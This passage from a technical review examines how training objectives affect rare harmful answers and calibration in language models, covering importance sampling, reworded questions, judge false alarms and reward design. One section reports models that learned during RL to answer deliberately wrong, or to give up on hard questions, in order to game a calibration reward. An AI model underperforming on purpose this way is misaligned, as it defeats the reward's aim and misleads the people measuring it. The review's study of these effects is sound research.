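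### Importance sampling

Direct sampling is expensive when harm is rare. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling, in which a less safe variant of the model supplies the answers and a weight corrects for the difference. Write $q$ for the model under test, $s$ for the variant, and $h(y)$ for a function that is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\sum_y q(y)\, h(y) = \sum_y s(y)\, \frac{q(y)}{s(y)}\, h(y) \approx \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{q(y_i)}{s(y_i)}\, h(y_i)$$

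where the $k$ answers $y_i$ come from the variant.

Suppose only one answer is harmful, with probability 0.0001 under the model and 0.2 under the variant. Its weight is 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. In 500 answers from the variant, about 100 are harmful, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, with a relative standard error of about 9%. If the 500 answers came from the model itself, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million answers to be equally precise.

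In practice, the reduction in samples is much smaller, because a question has many possible harmful answers and their weights vary widely. Angell and colleagues matched estimates from 10,000 direct samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 samples. The method also worked for inventing facts and agreeing excessively with the user, each tested on 20 leading but harmless questions. It helped more with excessive agreement, which was rarer.

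The variant must give some probability to every harmful answer that the model might give, or the estimate will leave that answer out. In terms of training objectives, the forward KL from the model to the variant must be finite. If the variant gives an answer only a tiny probability, a few hundred samples may miss it and make the estimate too low. Direct sampling can expose such errors only when harm is fairly common. At a true probability of 0.001, even 10,000 direct samples give a 95% interval of about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Angell and colleagues excluded questions with no harmful answer in 10,000 samples from the comparison, so their smallest estimates, some below one in a billion, are unchecked.

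### Reworded and unseen questions

The probability of a harmful answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 versions of each of 309 questions, without asking it to make them more effective at drawing harmful answers. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 0.19 with the worst rewording. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in eight million to 0.28.

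Direct sampling confirmed the pattern. With 100 answers to each of 100 questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewordings. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Comparing one original with the worst of 25 versions exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording, and some versions also softened the request. One, about a disputed credit card charge, left out the user's admission of wanting to "trick" the shop. Still, a one-in-a-million estimate for a single wording is weak evidence about the total risk from people asking the same thing in different words.

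To predict the risk from new questions, let $F(\tau)$ be the share of test questions whose probability of harm is at most $\tau$. The chance that at least one of $n$ new questions exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

If 1% of test questions have a probability above 0.1 of drawing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new questions will too. Angell and colleagues pooled the 7,725 rewordings, used a random 30% to estimate $F$, and predicted the worst cases in the remaining 70% well. But a random split puts rewordings of almost every original question in both parts, so the test shows that the method extends to new wordings but is much weaker evidence that it extends to new topics.

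### Forecasting failures beyond the test set

The formula also cannot predict a question riskier than any in the test set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate instead in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They convert each question's probability $p$ of drawing out the unwanted behaviour into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for high enough scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls in a straight line as that score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones.

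Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a $10^{-6}$ probability of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and a straight-line forecast shrinks it by another third with every tenfold increase in questions. This gives a probability of about 0.002 for the riskiest question in 10,000 and 0.017 for the riskiest in 100,000.

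Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models and their base versions, using up to 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for the riskiest question, made from 100 to 1,000 test questions, were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little computation but is only a stand-in for a harmful answer. The forecasts were also accurate in a smaller test on sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where an answer counted if it contained the keyword. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users ask different kinds of questions over time.

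Rarity can also come entirely from the input. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a deterministic model outputs a particular token when its inputs are drawn at random. The models had one to four layers, small enough to run on about four billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. When the methods were limited to 65,536 runs, importance sampling did best, followed by extrapolation from the model's internal activity and then direct sampling.

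Wu and Hilton remain interested in the second approach because importance sampling has to find examples of the failure, which may be impossible. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to make it infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the hash's outputs as random.

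Later work covers current commercial models, but does not repeat harmful questions. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of runaway answer length in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to the models' internals. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had new GPT-5-series models answer real past conversations. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, mostly because the simulation did not reproduce real operating conditions closely enough. Williams and colleagues add that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in 10 million. By the same arithmetic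 as before, the chance of seeing such a failure is about 10%.

### False alarms from the judge

When harm is very rare, a judge's mistakes can outnumber the real cases. If $\theta$ is the true rate of harm, $r$ the share of harmful answers the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

$$r\theta + f(1 - \theta)$$

With a true rate of $\theta = 0.0001$, a detection rate of $r = 0.9$ and a false-alarm rate of $f = 0.001$, the measured rate is 0.00109, about 11 times the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about rare violations in general, that false alarms matter much more than missed cases.

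Counting questions with at least one flagged answer magnifies the effect of the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 50,000 harmless answers, 18% of questions with 10,000 harmless answers each would have at least one flagged, which is enough to account for Olmo-3-7B's entire result. The same error rate would explain much less of Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0%. To produce that figure through false alarms alone, the judge would have to wrongly flag about one answer in 7,400.

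Nobody has measured this judge's error rate on ordinary refusals that precisely. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels and found that even the best wrongly flagged 3.9% of harmless answers on one dataset and 5.8% on another. The rate on plain refusals must be lower, because at these rates every question in the experiment would have had a flagged answer. Mu's datasets contain responses to deliberate attacks, which are harder to judge than plain refusals, and Mu tested a different version of the StrongREJECT judge from the one Angell and colleagues used.

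*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Human labellers reviewed 6,642 answers that the same version of the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed that 1,437 of them (22%) were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its counts and score distribution support the lower figure.) Many of these answers came from attacks that garble the model's output, and the threshold for flagging was 0.5 instead of 0.75, so the judge was probably more accurate in the repeated-question experiment. Even so, one flagged answer in 10,000 is weak evidence that a question has a tail of harmful answers, while 20 would be much stronger evidence unless the judge keeps making the same mistake.

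In principle, a correction is possible. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard formula from medical screening, which here becomes

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{r - f}$$

For the example above, the correction gives back 0.0001, but only if $f$ is known precisely. If people check 1,000 harmless answers and find one false alarm, the 95% interval for $f$ runs from about 0.00003 to 0.006, and the corrected rate of harm could be anything from zero to 0.0012. Having people read the flagged answers is more practical, since there are few of them at these rates, but it would not find harm that the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged no failures where people found some, and concludes that a measured rate of zero from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate.

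### A tail that survives preference training

False alarms probably inflate the figures, but they are unlikely to account for all of the tail in the weaker models. The tail still cannot be attributed to likelihood training, because the developers of all five models combined SFT with preference training, some added RL, and the models differ in size and data. The experiment shows that rare harmful answers remain after such training, but not which stage left them there or how heavy the tail was before safety training.

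A small remaining probability of harmful answers would also be unsurprising after RL alone, because RL can penalise only the answers it samples. A run that draws 16 answers to each of 100,000 harmful prompts would produce about 160 harmful answers to learn from if each answer had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, but only one or two if the chance were 1 in a million.

Existing comparisons of training stages don't settle the matter. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that average harmfulness rose substantially after SFT on reasoning tasks but hardly changed after RL with automatic checks of correctness. However, the average can stay the same while harm spreads over more questions. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which compares public checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RL, cautions that differences between stages do not isolate the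 effect of an objective.

### An experiment to separate the objectives

A proper test could use f-DPG to train several copies of one model with forward KL and several with reverse KL, all towards the same target. The starting model would need a known rate of rare harmful answers. In one condition, the target would keep harm at the original rate while changing something else, such as style. In another, the reward would lower the target rate of harm to one in a million.

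The hedging claim predicts more harm under forward KL in both conditions. In the first, reverse KL can drop a rare answer with little increase in loss, and in the second, it penalizes excess harmful answers more strongly. If both divergences produced similar tails of rare harmful answers, the cause would more likely be the target or the limits of sampling. Separate SFT runs on data with no harmful examples, one in 10,000, and one in 1,000 would show how much of the tail comes from the fine-tuning data and how much remains from earlier training. The test questions should include rewordings and topics absent from training.

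Such a test would need about 120,000 direct answers from each model to distinguish a probability of 0.0001 from 0.0002 on a single question, with a gap of two standard errors. Importance sampling might reduce that to between 6,000 and 12,000, and pooling questions would reduce it further. But importance sampling would require a less safe variant of each trained model, and a variant that missed some of the forward-KL model's more scattered harmful answers would hide the effect being tested. The test would therefore also need some direct sampling as a check. People would need to read the flagged answers without knowing which model wrote them, in case a difference in style affects the judge's decisions.

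A first step that needs less compute would be to repeat harmful questions thousands of times on the public checkpoints of one model family. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracks confident false answers across the base, SFT, DPO and RL versions of such a family, holding answer length nearly constant. The same design would show at which stage rare harmful answers become more or less frequent, but not whether the divergence, the reward or the data caused the change.

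## Calibration after supervised, preference and reinforcement training

If the committing claim is right, a model trained with RL will be more overconfident than the same model trained with SFT. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared SFT, RL (using GRPO) and DPO. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter chat model, with each method for 1,600 steps on the same questions from seven tasks.

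| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random confidences score 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. It measures only ranking, so a model with confidence 0.99 in every right answer and 0.98 in every wrong one has an AUROC of 1 even if it is badly calibrated.

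Confidence here is calculated from the model's output probabilities, not taken from a number in its answer. On the four tasks with fixed options, such as yes-or-no questions about a passage, Xie and colleagues divided the probability of the chosen option by the total probability of all the options. If "yes" has probability 0.45 and "no" has 0.05, the confidence in "yes" is 0.9. On the three open-ended tasks (school mathematics, and trivia with and without retrieved documents), the model first wrote an answer, then replied "yes" or "no" when asked whether that answer was correct. The confidence was the probability of "yes" divided by the total for both replies.

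### Sixty questions out of a hundred

Xie and colleagues explain the result with the likelihood argument that SFT should make the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, provided the data are representative.

Take 100 yes-or-no questions that a model cannot tell apart, 60 of which have the answer "yes". If the model gives "yes" the probability $q$ on each of them, the log-likelihood of the labels is

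$$60 \log q + 40 \log (1 - q)$$

which is highest at $q = 0.6$. The model is then calibrated on these questions. Reverse KL to the same frequencies has the same optimum, so the calibration comes from the target and not from the direction of the divergence.

RL with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has a different optimum. The expected reward per question is

$$0.6\, q + 0.4\, (1 - q) = 0.4 + 0.2\, q$$

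which keeps rising until $q = 1$. A model that says "yes" every time gets 60 questions right, while one that says "yes" 60% of the time gets only 52 right on average.

A KL penalty limits this only if it is strong. Suppose the reference model is calibrated and gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. The formulas for the two penalties then give these optimal probabilities of "yes".

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
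|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 0.001 | over 0.999 | 0.998 |

Xie and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.001. At that strength, the penalty does little to preserve calibration in either direction, and the reward accounts for nearly all of the overconfidence.

DPO has a similar problem for a different reason. In these 100 questions, "yes" is the preferred answer 60 times and the rejected one 40 times. DPO correctly learns a 60% probability that "yes" is preferred, but it changes the model's own log-odds of "yes" by the log-odds of that preference divided by $\beta$, which was 0.05 in this experiment. The model's odds of "yes" therefore grow from 1.5 to $1.5^{21}$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9998.

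The trivia results fit this account well. Xie and colleagues sorted each model's answers by confidence into ten equal groups. After GRPO, average confidence was 0.011 or less in each of the five lowest groups, although between 14% and 44% of the answers in those groups were right. Confidence jumped to 0.96 in the next group, where 67% of the answers were right, and was 1.00 in the top four. Before training, the jump came too early, with confidence already at 0.98 in a group where only 34% of the answers were right. GRPO moved the jump to around 50% right answers, which is where "yes" becomes the better reply under a right-or-wrong reward.

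The GRPO model was overconfident about some answers and underconfident about others, as if it rounded every probability to 0 or 1. The SFT model's confidence rose gradually from 0.12 in the lowest group to 0.94 in the highest, while its accuracy rose from 5% to 98%.

This matters when a system has to decide which answers to check. Xie and colleagues let two of the models look up documents for trivia questions whenever their confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the original model's threshold from 0.01 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 21.5% to 30.6%. The SFT model, with a threshold of 0.7, looked up 58% of questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up every question.

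### Did GRPO and DPO damage calibration?

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence. Their numbers support a weaker conclusion, because both methods lowered ECE on all seven tasks. The starting model had also already been trained with GRPO in the last stage of its original training, so the experiment has no baseline from before RL. It shows that SFT repaired calibration and more RL did not.

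Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE after GRPO to better accuracy, which is plausible. When a model's confidence is close to 1 on every question, its ECE is close to its error rate. On the yes-or-no questions, for instance, the GRPO model had an error rate of 12.3% and an ECE of 0.120.

The fall in AUROC after DPO comes from one task, school mathematics, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks stayed at about 0.81. The rejected answer in the mathematics pairs was an empty string, so the model could not learn from them to tell good solutions from bad ones. The model also got only 6% of the mathematics questions wrong, so the estimate is based on few errors. After GRPO, the average AUROC was about the same, though AUROC fell on news topics and rose on trivia.

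The SFT result is also less general than it looks. The training data included the question of whether an answer was correct, labelled with the right "yes" or "no", so SFT trained the model directly on what the test measured. The comparison with GRPO is fair because GRPO used the same question with a right-or-wrong reward, but a developer who fine-tunes on ordinary chat answers should not expect an ECE of 0.034. For open-ended tasks, SFT also used the model's own correct solutions. When Xie and colleagues trained on the original human-written mathematics solutions instead, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%.

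GLM-4-9B, another chat model they tested without extra training, is also puzzling because its ECE on the four fixed-option tasks was only 0.016 to 0.086. Xie and colleagues say that nearly all modern models finish training with RL. If GLM-4-9B did too, RL does not always ruin calibration.

### Confidence after a chain of reasoning

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between SFT and GRPO. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and separately on 500 prompts that the model had to label safe or unsafe. They measured confidence as the probability of the final answer token. The table gives ECE for the 4-billion-parameter model. The models were not trained on OpenBookQA or XSTest.

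| Test set | Before training | SFT | GRPO | GRPO with a modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.210 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.129 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.019 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.243 | 0.053 | 0.110 | 0.071 |
| XSTest | 0.182 | 0.083 | 0.122 | 0.089 |

GRPO was about 3 percentage points more accurate than SFT on average. It lowered ECE compared with the starting model on every test set and at every model size, but Yaldiz and colleagues attribute this mostly to higher accuracy, since nearly all of its confidences stayed close to 1. These runs had no KL penalty, so the direction of a penalty cannot explain the results.

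The SFT models answered in a single token, while the GRPO models reasoned first. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 reasoned answers per question from the models before training and found that the final token had a probability above 0.99 in at least 94% of them, whether or not the answer was right. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different label, the model switched to that label at least 92% of the time, again with near certainty.

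After a chain of reasoning, the probability of the answer token measures how clearly that reasoning points to a conclusion. It is weak evidence of whether another chain of reasoning would reach the same one. Suppose a model reasons its way to A in 70% of samples and to B in the other 30%, and gives the final token a probability of 0.99 each time. The token probabilities would make the model look overconfident, even though its 70:30 distribution over answers might be perfectly calibrated. Comparing an SFT model that answers directly with a GRPO model that reasons therefore mixes the effect of the objective with the effect of reasoning.

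The last column of the table comes closer to isolating the effect of the objective. Yaldiz and colleagues kept GRPO for the reasoning but trained the answer token with a likelihood loss. The target was probability 1 on the answer if it was right, and equal probability on every option if it was wrong. Accuracy stayed about the same in most cases, though it fell from 81.8% to 79.2% on CommonsenseQA for the 4-billion-parameter model.

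This loss has some overconfidence built in. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and there are $K$ options, the average target for the chosen option is

$$p + \frac{1 - p}{K}$$

With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time should end up with a confidence of 0.95. This may partly explain why SFT remained better calibrated on the moderation prompts.

### Grouping answers by meaning

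Sampling many answers and measuring how often they agree can avoid the problem with the final token. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The share of samples in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where the largest group holds 70% of the samples, that group is right 70% of the time, and likewise for other percentages.

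Pretraining does not directly optimize for semantic calibration, since its loss concerns only the next token. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it arises because pretraining should make the adjustments to confidence that reduce this loss. For example, if a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on questions it answers correctly only 60% of the time, lowering that confidence to 0.6 would reduce its loss by about 0.023 nats per question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment can reduce its loss.

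To make the adjustment, a model has to predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first word. This is easy for a question about the capital of France but hard for a problem that takes ten steps to solve. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that pretrained models would be calibrated when answering directly but might not be when reasoning step by step.

More than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters mostly supported this. Pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics, and larger models were no better calibrated than small ones. Chat models were often overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues also fine-tuned small add-ons to Qwen2.5 models to predict each model's own answers to school mathematics problems. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

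A comparison of three models built on Mistral-7B tested where in the pipeline calibration breaks: the pretrained model, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This agrees with the likelihood argument, but the result comes from only one family of models, and the DPO stage brought new data as well as a new loss.

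Pretrained models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems were underconfident. On school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality of the samples. If 24 of 50 samples agree on the right answer and the rest are scattered among other answers, semantic confidence is 0.48 on a question the model gets right. Likelihood training therefore does not guarantee calibration, and its errors can run in the opposite direction from those the committing claim predicts. RL that concentrated such a model's answers on the most common one could improve its calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that chat models reasoning step by step were still underconfident on school mathematics, but overconfident on harder, competition-style problems.

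### Instruction tuning as a whole

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 reported that RLHF had damaged the model's calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed reports on nine later releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. Evidence on recent models therefore has to come from outside the companies that develop them.

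*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Instruction tuning here means everything a developer does to turn a pretrained model into a chat model. The paper also tested whether the chat template, the formatting that marks the turns of a conversation, caused miscalibration. Expected calibration error (ECE) in this experiment covers the probabilities of all four answer options.

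| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned, no chat template | Instruction-tuned, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, instruction tuning added 0.131 to ECE and the template added another 0.027. Accuracy rose at the same time, so here the damage to calibration is real and larger than ECE alone suggests. But instruction tuning usually combines SFT with preference training or RL, and this comparison cannot separate their effects. The damage also ranges from 0.05 for the larger Llama model to 0.36 for the smaller Gemma model, which suggests that it depends on each developer's data and settings rather than on a feature that all post-training shares.

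Stated confidence is much worse calibrated. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models to give a percentage for each option, the average ECE was 0.39 for the pretrained models and 0.61 for the chat models with their chat template. A pretrained model's answer probabilities can therefore be well calibrated even when the percentages it writes are badly calibrated. Likelihood training fits the model to its training text, which seldom contains accurate percentages for the model's own chances of being right.

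A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented an answer as the user's instead of the model's own, the model's average confidence in it fell by 0.16 to 0.27, depending on how they measured confidence, and ECE fell by 0.10 to 0.26. The weights were the same in both cases, so changing the conversation's format can remove some of the overconfidence without retraining.

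### When ECE falls and overconfidence rises

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics and separated overconfidence from accuracy with a second measure. It averages the gap between confidence and accuracy only over groups of answers where confidence is too high. (The formula they print could never exceed ECE, and their results often do, so they presumably averaged over those groups alone.)

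| Confidence measure | Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before GRPO | 49.0 | 0.311 | 0.312 |
| Token probabilities | After GRPO | 60.4 | 0.248 | 0.362 |
| Stated number | Before GRPO | 46.4 | 0.435 | 0.426 |
| Stated number | After GRPO | 57.4 | 0.372 | 0.363 |

When confidence was measured by token probabilities, GRPO lowered ECE but raised overconfidence. During training, average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. This is better evidence of damage from RL than the Qwen3-4B experiment. Overconfidence in the model's stated confidence levels fell, however, because the model already stated high confidence before training and then became more accurate. A claim that RL makes models overconfident therefore needs to specify how confidence was measured.

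Ma and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to mode collapse. A model that has settled on one correct solution is right to be fully confident on the training questions, but it is just as confident on new ones, where it is often wrong. This explanation also fits the f-DPO experiments, where ECE rose with longer training and weaker penalties for every divergence tested.

### A reward that favours the true probability

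If the right-or-wrong reward causes the problem, a different reward should fix it without any change of divergence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write an answer and then state its confidence $s$ as a number between 0 and 1. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and $s$. A right answer therefore earns $1 - (1-s)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-s^2$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

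$$p\left[1 - (1-s)^2\right] - (1-p)\, s^2 = p^2 - (s - p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when $s = p$, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 when the model states a confidence of 0.6 and 0.20 when it states 1. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and they call the squared error the Brier score. The first term, $p^2$, rises with $p$, so the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

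*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives Damani and colleagues' reward, scaled by one half, in a different way. It starts with a test in which a right answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one loses $t$, and no answer earns nothing, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. If the model answers whenever its stated confidence $s$ exceeds $t$, then averaging over all values of $t$ from 0 to 1 gives a reward of $s - s^2/2$ for a right answer and $-s^2/2$ for a wrong one.

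Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with no earlier RL, was trained on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. The table compares the new reward with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, using the model's stated confidence for both.

| Model | Accuracy, trained task (%) | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, six other tasks (%) | ECE, six other tasks |
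|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Reward with squared error | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward gave an ECE of 0.37, equal to the error rate, as would happen if a model always claimed to be certain. On the six tasks outside the training data, it raised ECE but hardly changed accuracy. The squared-error reward cut ECE to less than a tenth on the trained task and to less than half on the others.

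Both runs used the same algorithm and starting model, and neither used a KL penalty. The new version changed the reward and also asked the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number. Adding that instruction to the ordinary RL model only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, so the change of reward removed most of the failure. For stated confidence, this is strong evidence against the committing claim's explanation.

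### What calibration rewards cost

The model trained by Damani and colleagues wrote longer answers, averaging 249 tokens compared with 92. Without the analysis of uncertainty, its answers averaged 113 tokens and its ECE was 0.09. The ECE of 0.21 outside the training data is still high, and the model sometimes stated high confidence in several answers that could not all be right.

In a separate experiment on mathematics, the new reward lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 at almost the same accuracy. A short round of SFT on examples of uncertainty analysis before RL lowered it further, to 0.08, and lowered ECE on other tasks from 0.25 to 0.18. But accuracy on those tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, which Damani and colleagues suspect happened because the SFT caused forgetting.

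Leaving out the reward for correctness does far more harm. With the squared error alone, a model that deliberately answers wrong and states a confidence of 0 gets a perfect score, while a model that tries to answer, has a 60% chance of being right and honestly reports that chance loses 0.24 on average. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that models do learn this strategy during RL. Qwen2.5-3B got almost every question wrong when trained on the squared error alone or on a logarithmic score alone.

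The balance between the two terms matters too. If the squared error counts double, the expected reward for a truthful confidence is

$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p - 1)$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. A deliberate error with zero confidence earns 0, so it pays to give up on any question that the model would probably get wrong. Tan and colleagues saw this on a version of the task that Damani and colleagues used. Compared with a right-or-wrong reward, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. On a set of difficult mathematics problems it fell to nearly zero. With equal weights, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary RL.

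The theory identifies a family of rewards that never favour a deliberate error. Some penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. In experiments on three small models, the calibration errors were mostly in the predicted direction. But the guarantee applies to the best possible model, which training may not produce. Training with one reward from this family reached only 33% on the easier mathematics problems, compared with 53% for ordinary RL.

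Ma and colleagues report a larger loss of accuracy from Damani and colleagues' method than its inventors did. Across five mathematics benchmarks, its accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 60.4% for GRPO. Part of that gap comes from the prompt, because GRPO scored 57.4% when it also had to state a confidence. On one programming benchmark, though, accuracy fell from 32.0% to 26.7%.

To avoid the loss, Ma and colleagues rewarded the solution tokens and the confidence tokens separately. The reward for the solution was based on correctness, and the reward for the confidence statement was based on how closely it matched the chance of success, which they estimated partly from how many of the model's eight attempts were right. Average accuracy on mathematics was 60.8%, about the same as with GRPO, and ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.372 for GRPO's stated confidence. When they merged the rewards again,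 accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

### Calibrating the answers themselves

A model whose stated confidence is well calibrated may still have a badly calibrated distribution over answers. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B after training with the reward of Damani and colleagues in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*. Samples with the same answer to a question often had quite different stated confidences, which did not track how many samples agreed.

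RL can also calibrate the distribution directly. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes an open-source project in which the model samples an option $a$ and earns $z_a - q_a$, where $z_a$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if not, and $q_a$ is the probability the model gave it. The average update is then

$$\sum_a q_a (z_a - q_a)\, \nabla \log q_a = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, \nabla \sum_a (z_a - q_a)^2$$

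so ordinary policy-gradient RL follows the squared error of the probabilities. In the example of 100 questions, "yes" earns $0.6 - q$ on average and "no" earns $q - 0.6$. The pressure to change vanishes at 0.6, where a right-or-wrong reward would have kept pushing towards 1.

This needs a short list of options whose probabilities the model can compute. For open questions, Yu and colleagues used agreement between samples instead. A right answer earned extra reward for agreeing with the other samples for the same question, and a wrong one earned extra for disagreeing with them. An ordinary reward gives every wrong answer zero, so a model that repeats one wrong answer scores the same as a model that gives several different ones. Under the new reward, the model that repeats its wrong answer scores lower.

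They trained three models on one set of questions and tested them on that set and three others. Confidence was measured by agreement among samples, except for the method of Damani and colleagues, which used the confidence the model stated. The table gives the average ECE.

| Model | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Squared-error reward (stated) | Agreement reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.163 | 0.108 |
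| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.199 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.184 | 0.130 |

The right-or-wrong reward barely changed ECE in any of the three models. The agreement reward lowered it substantially but somewhat reduced accuracy on the training task, where Llama got 27.0% right compared with 30.8% after ordinary RL. It does this by making the model's errors less consistent, so a person who asks the same question twice is more likely to notice that something is wrong. Someone who asks only once sees one wrong answer and can't see the inconsistency.

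## False answers after supervised fine-tuning

SFT can make a model state more falsehoods even when every training answer is true. One explanation is that the answers contain facts the model did not learn in pretraining, so it learns to make specific claims whether or not it knows them. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing such facts from the training answers.

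### Matching training answers to what a model knows

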